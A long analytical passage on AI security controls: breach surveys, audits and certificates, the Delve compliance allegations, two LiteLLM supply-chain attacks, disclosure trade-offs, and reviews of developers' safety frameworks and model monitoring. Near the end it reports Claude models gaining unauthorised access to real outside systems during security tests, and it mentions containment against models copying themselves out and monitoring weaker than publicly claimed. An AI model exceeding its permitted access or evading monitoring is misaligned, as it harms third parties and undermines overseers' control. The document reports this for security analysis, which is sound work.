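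The sample is also a problem. Every organisation in it had a breach, so it leaves out any that avoided breaches, including those that did so through good access control. Some of the 602 may use hardly any AI, and so had little need for AI access controls and little chance of an AI breach. Including them would make the controls look less useful than they are. IBM warns in its 2025 report that its sample is not a statistical one, that it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and that nobody tested whether those that declined to take part were different. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells access management products.

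It is also unclear whether access controls on a model would have stopped these incidents. The most common causes in the 2026 survey were compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%) (IBM, 2026). In 2025, 24% of organisations with AI incidents reported model inversion, which someone with a valid account can attempt without breaking any access rule.

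IBM nevertheless treats the connection as causal. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes IBM as saying that the results of weak access control include "incidents driven by basic enforcement gaps". The survey does not demonstrate this, though it may well be true, since a system that lets anyone in is easier to misuse. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the finding that 53% of breached organisations had not encrypted their sensitive data, but that figure has no comparison group.

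The surveys also point to a risk that an inventory of controls cannot cover, which is staff using AI tools without approval ("shadow AI"). In 2026, 43% of the organisations had an incident involving such tools, up from 20% the year before. That was twice the share that had breaches of their own AI models or applications. Of the hospital's six technical and organisational measures, only the annual training might stop a nurse from pasting a discharge letter into a public chatbot.

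### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would recruit organisations that use similar AI systems, before any of them had a breach. Suppose a supplier sells the same assistant to many hospitals and has built a filter that limits each search to records the asker may read. The supplier could switch the filter on now for a randomly chosen half of the hospitals, and a year later for the rest. No hospital would be less protected than before, and the random choice would spread well-run hospitals about evenly between the two halves.

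The researchers would test the controls themselves, for example with a planted psychiatric note. They would also need to look equally hard for breaches at every hospital, because otherwise hospitals with good monitoring would again seem to have the most breaches. They could put fictitious patients in every hospital's records and watch for anyone who obtains their details.

The main obstacle is the number of hospitals needed. If 5% of hospitals without the filter had an AI breach in a year, and the filter halved that rate, the study would need about 900 hospitals with the filter and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few suppliers have that many hospital customers. If breaches were rarer, the study would need even more hospitals.

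A cheaper option is to compare each organisation that has had an AI breach with several similar ones that have not, using records of their controls from before the breach. This would avoid the hindsight problem, but well-run organisations might still differ in other ways. Insurers are well placed to do it, because companies describe their controls when they apply for cover and report breaches when they claim. They would not need decades of data, since two of the insurers behind Woods and Seymour's evidence were less than eight years old. Woods and Seymour also want governments to publish more data on incidents, and see an opportunity in a 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report them. For AI, such reports would need to include which controls the organisation had listed and which were working on the day of the breach.

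## What do certificates and audits verify?

A hospital choosing an assistant can't wait for a trial with 1,800 hospitals, so it will probably ask the supplier for a certificate or an audit report. Either one means that someone outside the supplier has checked something, but its value depends on which systems they looked at, what evidence they tested, and whether anyone tried to break in.

### Scope, evidence and payment

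SOC 2 is the audit American companies most often request from their technology suppliers. The AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, sets its standards, and only accounting firms can issue the report. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly.

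The supplier decides which of these subjects to include and where the audited system begins and ends, so it could have a favourable report on its customer database that does not cover the servers running its model. The supplier also writes the description of the system and chooses most of the controls, because SOC 2 sets criteria and lets companies decide how to meet them.

Auditors gather evidence by asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and repeating a control to see if they get the same result. Asking takes the least effort and gives the weakest evidence. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed auditor may take the client's word on matters that need testing.

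When staff carry out a control many times a year, auditors usually test a sample of those instances. Suppose 400 of the invented hospital's nurses changed wards last year, and eight of them kept access to their old ward's records. An auditor who checks 25 of the 400 at random has a 59% chance of missing all eight. Sampling works well for finding common failures, but it can miss rare ones, and a single failure may be enough for an attacker.

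The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor. Professional rules require auditors to stay independent, but a firm that often finds problems may lose clients to one that finds fewer. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect audit evidence, and some refer their customers to accounting firms. Auditors interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy like pulling data directly from a client's systems instead of collecting screenshots. They are less happy with vendors who promise a report within weeks or even hours, since an accounting firm that depends on these referrals has a reason to meet those deadlines.

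### What each kind of check covers

| Check | What the assessors examine | Period | What the hospital could learn about line 1, role-based access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of the controls | One date | The access rules were suitable on 1 March |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design of the controls and how they operated | Usually 3 to 12 months | Most or all of the sampled nurses lost their old access on time |
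| ISO 27001 | The management of information security | Usually a three-year certificate, with yearly visits | Someone is responsible for access rights and reviews them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management of AI | The same | Someone has considered the risks of the assistant |
| Penetration test | Whether testers can break into an agreed set of systems | Days or weeks | Testers with a clerk's account did or did not get a neighbour's record |
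| Red-team exercise | Whether testers can reach a goal, such as copying patient records, by any permitted route | Weeks or months | Testers did or did not find a way around the access rules |

A Type 2 report comes closest of these to evidence that a control worked throughout a period, which auditors call operating effectiveness, but it covers only a past period. The two ISO standards cover management systems, meaning how an organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. An organisation can meet them and still leave a weakness unfixed, as long as it properly documents its decision to accept the risk.

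Penetration tests and red-team exercises are attempted attacks, so they come closest to testing whether a control stops a particular attacker. A failed attempt is evidence only about attackers with similar skills, time and access. AI developers often use "red-teaming" to mean writing hostile prompts to make a model misbehave, so a supplier that lists it may never have had anyone attack its servers or staff accounts.

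Suppliers publish far more certificates than tests, as Staufer and colleagues found for AI agents.

### The case for audits

Without an audit, the hospital would have only the supplier's word. An auditor can ask for the list of nurses who changed wards and compare it with the access records, which a customer normally has no right to see. A supplier that expects this check may also correct its records beforehand. One audit can serve hundreds of customers, who would otherwise each have to send a questionnaire and trust the answers.

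HITRUST argues that the AI industry has plenty of standards but lacks a reliable way to check whether organisations have put them into practice. The requirements in its AI security certification address 13 threats, including data poisoning, prompt injection, model extraction and model inversion. The list doesn't name membership inference, but the certification requires limits on output detail and query rates, which may help against some versions of it.

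HITRUST attaches the AI certificate to one of its general security assessments, which makes it harder for a supplier to earn the certificate while neglecting ordinary security. The certificate lasts one year with the two lighter assessments and two years with the most demanding one. It requires more than paperwork, since suppliers must also have a security evaluation such as AI red-teaming.

Only organisations that provide an AI system can get the certificate. This excludes a company whose staff paste documents into someone else's chatbot and a developer whose software nobody has installed yet. HITRUST also warns that the certificate does not settle questions of AI privacy or ethics.

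Small organisations can reuse some of their cloud provider's results. HITRUST estimates that health companies may be able to meet over 85% of the requirements in an assessment with results from a certified provider. This could save a small hospital a lot of work, but the remaining requirements probably include those that depend on the hospital itself, such as deciding who gets an account.

HITRUST says its approach works, citing the low number of breaches that certified organisations report. But organisations that pay for a demanding audit may have been more careful to begin with.

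### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other audits. It promised to make the process much faster with AI, and investors valued the company at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver accused the company of faking compliance (*Delve*, 2026).

The accusations are based on the author's experience as a customer, notes from other customers, and a leaked spreadsheet with links to audit reports. According to DeepDelver, Delve's software came with completed evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and customers only had to click to accept it. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything. More than 99% of its recent customers supposedly used the same two audit firms.

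The allegation about "trust pages" bears most directly on security inventories. A trust page is a public list of a company's security measures, usually written for customers. DeepDelver's employer could reportedly publish a full one on its first day, before doing any of the work. The page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises, and it still listed them when the process ended, although neither had happened.

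DeepDelver also says that Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the testers had received the full $6,000, they would have earned $30 an hour.

This account also reflects badly on DeepDelver's own company, which adopted inaccurate policies because nobody had time to rewrite them and used the trust page to help close deals. This is close to what Angst and colleagues call symbolic adoption, except that the staff knew the policies were inaccurate.

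Corporate Compliance Insights summarises the allegation that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Some repetition is normal, because auditors use standard wording and small software companies often have similar controls. Repeated mistakes are harder to explain if an auditor read each report closely. Before the affair, an auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that the reports of some high-volume firms were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

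Delve denies the accusations. According to TechInformed, it replied on 20 March that it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Four days later, it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

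Some facts are not in dispute. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and one of the founders described this as "parting ways". TechCrunch then reported that Delve was dropping some audit firms from its network. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve's chief executive conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. That is an admission of poor quality, but not that anyone fabricated evidence.

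The only official response that has surfaced is a notice on the AICPA's web page about these audits, *System and Organization Controls*. In it, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises action against any members who did not follow professional standards and helps state regulators deal with unlicensed firms. The central accusation remains unproven, since no finding against Delve or its auditors has surfaced.

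The affair also raised the question of who checks the auditors. Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that state boards oversee individual accountants and the Securities and Exchange Commission steps in when a public company is affected, but that it is less clear who checks reports on private companies. Accounting firms review one another's work under an AICPA scheme, but Lema, a technology vendor, points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review.

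### LiteLLM's first malicious release

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, which makes open-source software that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 AI models. Companies that run it often give it their passwords and keys for AI services, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. LiteLLM's website described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified, according to TechInformed. Delve had handled the certification.

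On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*).

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process (the automated steps that turn source code into a release) used to look for known flaws. A criminal group had compromised Trivy, and the build process automatically installed the bad version. The malicious LiteLLM releases could steal cloud keys, publishing credentials and keys for AI services. An inventory entry such as "automated vulnerability scanning" would have been accurate even while LiteLLM was using the compromised scanner.

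LiteLLM said at the time that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software, was safe because its build instructions named exact versions of each component. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK describes this estimate as a reconstruction of who was exposed and says it needs independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

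Nothing connects Delve to the attack, but the two stories broke within days of each other, and LiteLLM soon left Delve. On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 again, this time with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. LiteLLM's technology chief said the company would choose the independent auditor itself, Digital Today reported.

LiteLLM also announced a new build process, records of how each release was built, and protection against tampering with releases. It hired a security firm, Veria Labs, to examine its main product and began paying outsiders who reported flaws. By the summer, a scan had to run on every proposed code change and again before every release, according to LiteLLM's *July Townhall Updates*.

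On 8 September, LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that its recertification was complete. The post mentions an independent auditor but does not name the firm or give the audit period or scope. LiteLLM therefore had a new SOC 2 report by October, but the post does not mention ISO 27001, so it is unclear whether the company had also regained that certificate.

### LiteLLM's second malicious release

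Six weeks later, on 21 October, LiteLLM published malware again. This time its own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version, in LiteLLM's words. The company's account, told by Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, is unusually frank:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file, and identified the exposed keys that they needed to revoke. They never revoked the master key.
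2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found an access token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The platform needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights. GitHub also treated it as having already passed the second login step.
3. The attacker ran programs inside LiteLLM's private repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who maintained the software.
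4. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository. The repository that controlled releases had strict approval rules, and the attacker could not get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.
5. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it.

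The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and had it blocked on PyPI by 13:23. It took them until 14:20 to remove the Docker images because they first had to wake the people with access. Docker had been the safe option in March, but customers who switched to it afterwards had no protection this time.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM, according to Microsoft's analysis. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports both findings. The number of victims could be much lower than the number of downloads, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no organisation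 had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, but someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

The table matches the steps to entries that could have appeared in an inventory. The wording of the entries is invented, except for the scans and build records, which LiteLLM had announced.

| What happened | Entry that would have looked sound | What the entry would have left out |
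|---|---|---|
| Staff removed the exposed file and identified the keys to revoke | "Procedure for leaked credentials" | One key still worked 136 days later |
| An experimental platform held the owner's token | "Least privilege"; "multi-factor login" | The token had full rights and skipped the second login step |
| The attacker switched off the approval rules | "Restricted approval of code changes" | The owner's account could remove the restriction |
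| The attacker started and approved the release | "Two-person approval of releases" | The software counted accounts, and one attacker controlled both |
| The release process used a malicious repository | "Security scan of every code change" | The malicious code did not have to come through LiteLLM's normal repository |
| The official process published the malware | "Signed releases with build records" | A signature identifies the signer and does not show that the code is safe |

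"Two-person approval" is the most awkward entry for an auditor because it was true both before and after LiteLLM relaxed the rule. The protection came from the physical device in the office, which the attacker could not have used with stolen tokens alone. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway. LiteLLM believes the attacker used the two engineers' tokens because that was less noticeable in the logs.

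### Settings that change after the audit

The relaxed release rule is an example of configuration drift, in which a system's settings move away from the ones somebody checked. LiteLLM's rule changed days before the attack, when its SOC 2 report was already six weeks old.

With AI agents, the settings may differ from the start. *AI Risk Quadrant*, a study from the second quarter of 2026 led by Eugene Neelou, scored 100 agents on how easily attackers can reach them, how much damage they could do, and how well they are defended. The same product's scores could differ by several points depending on whether the researchers assessed the version the vendor ships or one a customer had configured, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. This gap was sometimes wider than the differences between whole types of agent. Neelou and colleagues advise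 buyers to score every product in both forms.

The study also found that 83% of vendors' claimed defences lacked independent verification, but it counted a defence as verified only if there was public evidence for it. SOC 2 reports are normally confidential, so a control that an auditor had tested thoroughly could still count as unverified. The figure is therefore the share of claimed defences that outsiders could not confirm, not the share that were missing or broken.

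Formal review may push vendors to build better defences. Business assistants were among the best defended agents, and many of the strongest products had inherited controls such as role-based access from older platforms. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer scored worst. Help Net Security quotes Neelou as saying that staff usually adopt these themselves, without the compliance review that large purchases go through. But the scoring rewards vendors that are open about their controls, and companies selling to large customers have more practice at documenting them. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found that business products had the most gaps in safety documentation.

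At the hospital, an administrator could cause drift just by giving the assistant's service account access to one more set of records. The supplier's certificate would remain valid, and its auditor would never learn of the change.

### Bad audits or the limits of auditing?

Defenders of auditing can reply that these cases are evidence only against bad audits. If the accusations against Delve are true, its customers never had a real audit. Experienced auditors had also been complaining about such reports before the affair. This is a good reply for Delve. It also holds up fairly well for LiteLLM's first malicious release, because certificates obtained through Delve are little evidence of what a careful auditor would have found.

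The October release is harder to explain this way. By then, LiteLLM had changed vendors, hired outside security testers, and obtained a new report from an auditor it had said it would choose itself. When it announced that report, the exposed master key had remained valid for 104 days after the leak. There is no sign that the auditor did anything wrong. The audit period may have ended before 27 May, or the experimental platform may have been outside the scope. Even if the audit covered both that date and the platform, the auditor could easily have missed the key. A sample of 25 keys out of 200 has a 12.5% chance of including any particular key.

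Better guidance for auditors exists, but it might not have helped. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has auditors confirm that model training, data processing and deployment are all in scope, and check the list of models against other records in case some are missing. Auditors should also confirm that someone retested earlier problems after fixing them. On keys, however, the guidelines suggest looking at access logs or the key replacement policy, and LiteLLM could have had an excellent policy and still forgotten one key.

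More demanding checks could have caught most of the failures:

| Failure | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Evidence written in advance (alleged) | The auditor takes records directly from the company's systems and speaks to the people named in them |
| Nearly identical reports (alleged) | A reviewer from outside compares many reports by the same audit firm |
| A compromised scanner in the build process | The auditor checks that build tools have fixed versions and cannot reach publishing credentials |
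| An exposed key that nobody revoked | After every leak, someone tries each exposed key to see whether it still works |
| An owner's token in an experimental tool | The auditor gets a complete list of tokens from GitHub and asks why each one needs its rights |
| A relaxed release rule | Software reports every change to the rule to someone who cannot make such changes |
| A malicious release through the official process | A red team starts with one stolen token and tries to publish a harmless test release |

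A small company could do most of these checks. Testing whether an old key still works takes a minute. The red-team exercise costs more, but it is the only check in the table that could have exposed the whole chain, including weaknesses nobody had thought to list. Pinning build tools to fixed versions would have kept out a newly compromised scanner in March, as long as nobody updated to the bad version during the attack.

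Like an audit, a technical test covers only what is in its scope. LiteLLM reports that it fixed several serious flaws after bringing in Veria Labs in the spring, including one that let attackers bypass the login under certain settings. The company says Veria Labs examined its proxy, the program that customers run. In October, the attacker came in through a leaked key and the release process, so even a perfect test of the proxy would not have stopped them.

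The relaxed rule is the one failure that a yearly audit is likely to miss, because it was in force for only a few days. An auditor could have asked in advance who could change the rule and whether anyone else had to approve the change. At LiteLLM, a single account could remove the rule, and a working token for that account was stored in an experimental tool.

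## How much security detail can be published?

Suppose a hospital requires multi-factor login for all but 150 of its accounts. If it publishes the exception, its list of security controls becomes more accurate, but attackers learn that some accounts are easier to take over. If it leaves the exception out, readers will assume that every account requires multi-factor login.

Some people want public lists of security controls to stay general because a detailed list would help attackers find out how a system is built and where it is weak. Others want more detail because nobody outside can check an entry like "multi-factor login", so vagueness protects an organisation from criticism as well as from attack. They can also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, from the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

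### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system, as long as the key, a short secret that its users can change, stays hidden. An army cannot keep a design secret for long if thousands of soldiers use it, but it can quickly replace a stolen key without retraining everyone.

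Modern cryptography works this way. The SHA-256 algorithm is public, and people trust it in large part because outside researchers have spent years trying to break it. Differential privacy also meets the standard, because its limit on membership inference holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. A supplier can publish ε, δ and the training procedure. The random noise has to stay secret, like a key, because anyone who knew its exact values could subtract it.

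RAND's cap on data leaving a server passes the test, because it slows a thief down whether or not the thief knows about it. Some controls fail it. Suppose a company instead has only an alarm that goes off when an employee copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief who knows the threshold can copy 49 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in three weeks without setting it off.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a standard for designing systems, and it does not imply that everyone should publish everything. A company with a weak alarm should build a better one, but publishing the alarm's threshold before then only helps thieves.

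### Which details help an attacker

Each detail therefore needs its own decision. A reasonable sorting might look like this:

| Detail | What an attacker gains | What a reader gains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption method and key length | Almost nothing, if the method is sound | Can rule out outdated encryption | Everyone |
| ε, δ and the unit they protect | Almost nothing | Can calculate the limit on membership inference | Everyone |
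| The attackers a control should stop | A rough idea of the effort needed | A claim that testers can try to disprove | Everyone |
| How many people can read the weights | Little | Can compare suppliers, or one supplier over time | Everyone |
| Who those people are | Targets for bribery or deception | Little | Auditors |
| Alarm thresholds and filter rules | A way to stay below them | Can judge what the alarm would miss | Auditors and testers |
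| Network layout | A map of the routes to valuable data | Little without expert help | Auditors and testers |
| Weaknesses nobody has fixed | A way in | A warning | Auditors and affected customers; everyone after the fix |

The hospital can often publish a number and keep the specifics private. If it reports "multi-factor login on 95% of staff accounts", readers learn that 5% of those accounts lack it. An attacker would probably have guessed that some did, and would still have to find them.

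AI is changing which security details are worth keeping secret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If attackers have tools like this, a company gains less by hiding which common software it uses, because they can search that software for flaws themselves. Hiding the layout of a private network still helps, because attackers cannot download it. Publishing an unfixed weakness is more dangerous than it used to be, because attackers can exploit it sooner.

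### What developers publish about protecting weights

Many leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It scores each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so a company may do more or less in practice.

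Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% in a category called risk treatment, which covers more than security. It includes three kinds of protection: "containment measures", safeguards against misuse, and positive evidence that a model is safe. Containment measures cover both security against theft and stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

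A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54% for risk treatment. This weakens the argument that companies must keep their commitments vague for security, because at least one of the twelve has already published each commitment behind that score. The argument may still hold for details that none of them disclosed.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation. Publishing a dated list of changes would make such weakening easy to see and give an attacker very little useful information.

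METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for an imaginary developer and does not present it as ideal. One measure in the summary, "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights", is vague, because a company could satisfy it by cutting the number of people with such access from 500 to 499. A much better entry commits the developer to meeting RAND's level 3 before developing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. This entry specifies the attackers and the deadline without revealing anything about the network, and testers could try to prove it wrong.

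Longer documents do not necessarily contain more about security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter of more than 65 pages on the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, but the chapter's section on the security of model weights takes up less than a page.

The Future of Life Institute's index is not much help on this subject. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, none of which is named for information security. The closest two cover risk treatment and rewards for people who report flaws. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's B− reflects good security. The index reports that several companies have published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes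 lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

### Redaction rules in California and the EU

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not routinely have to send it to a regulator. The state's emergency services office does receive summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

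A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is hard to prove that someone failed to act "as appropriate". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint of this kind from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who objects that the company supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

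Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials therefore see more of a company's framework than Californian officials do, although the European public may see less of it than the public in California does.

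But even an unredacted framework may contain little security detail, because the code asks for a "high-level description" of measures. Officials may find only "encryption of model weights" in the full text and learn no more than a reader of the summary. To find out where the company keeps the encryption keys, they would have to request further documents under the AI Act.

### What private access changed

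Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

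Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had this kind of access when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Without the review, readers of the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, however carefully they read. They now know to lower their confidence, but not by how much, because the examples are still secret. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither.

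*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case outside security. It compares what Anthropic wrote in the public and private versions of its August report about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, the company said the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty.

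Giving outside assessors deeper access can also leave the public with less of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kerckhoffs's principle does not address this concern, because it is about people trying to break into a system, and a competitor can benefit from a research result without breaking in.

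METR negotiated the right to say that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement that the companies withheld nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. A hospital's supplier could add such a statement to the public summary of an audit at almost no risk.

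The arrangement still depends on trusting the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has only the access Anthropic chooses to give. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

METR's record partly answers the objection that an evaluator will try to please the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. METR agreed in both cases that the catastrophic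 risk was low, but an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have published these findings. The objection about access is harder to answer, because a company can end an evaluator's access just when the findings become inconvenient, whereas a regulator can have a legal right to stay.

### Confidential reports, test results and incident reports

Few organisations will have evaluators working inside them. A hospital is more likely to ask its supplier for the full report of a penetration test under a confidentiality agreement. This gives the hospital the detail it needs, provided someone on its staff can understand the report. But the hospital cannot warn others about what it reads, and every other customer has to request and review the report for itself.

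The supplier could also publish the result of a test without the method:

> In March, two outside testers with ordinary nurse accounts spent ten days trying to obtain psychiatric notes through the assistant. They found two ways to do so. We have closed both, and the testers confirmed the fixes in April.

A published summary of a penetration test can state what kind of attacker the testers imagined, how hard they tried and what happened. Readers learn far more from this than from the phrase "regular penetration tests", while an attacker learns almost nothing about how to get in. However, the supplier can choose which tests to publish. A supplier with a 30% chance of passing any one test has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Readers should therefore look for a promise, made before testing starts, to publish every result.

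Incident reports can go into much more detail, because the organisation has usually fixed the problem by then. Examples include LiteLLM's account of its October attack and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The latter reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An inventory entry such as "tests run in an isolated environment" would have been wrong without its writers knowing.

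The main drawback is that an organisation can report only the incidents it finds. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 records of test sessions. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some sessions with internet access. These sessions included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.
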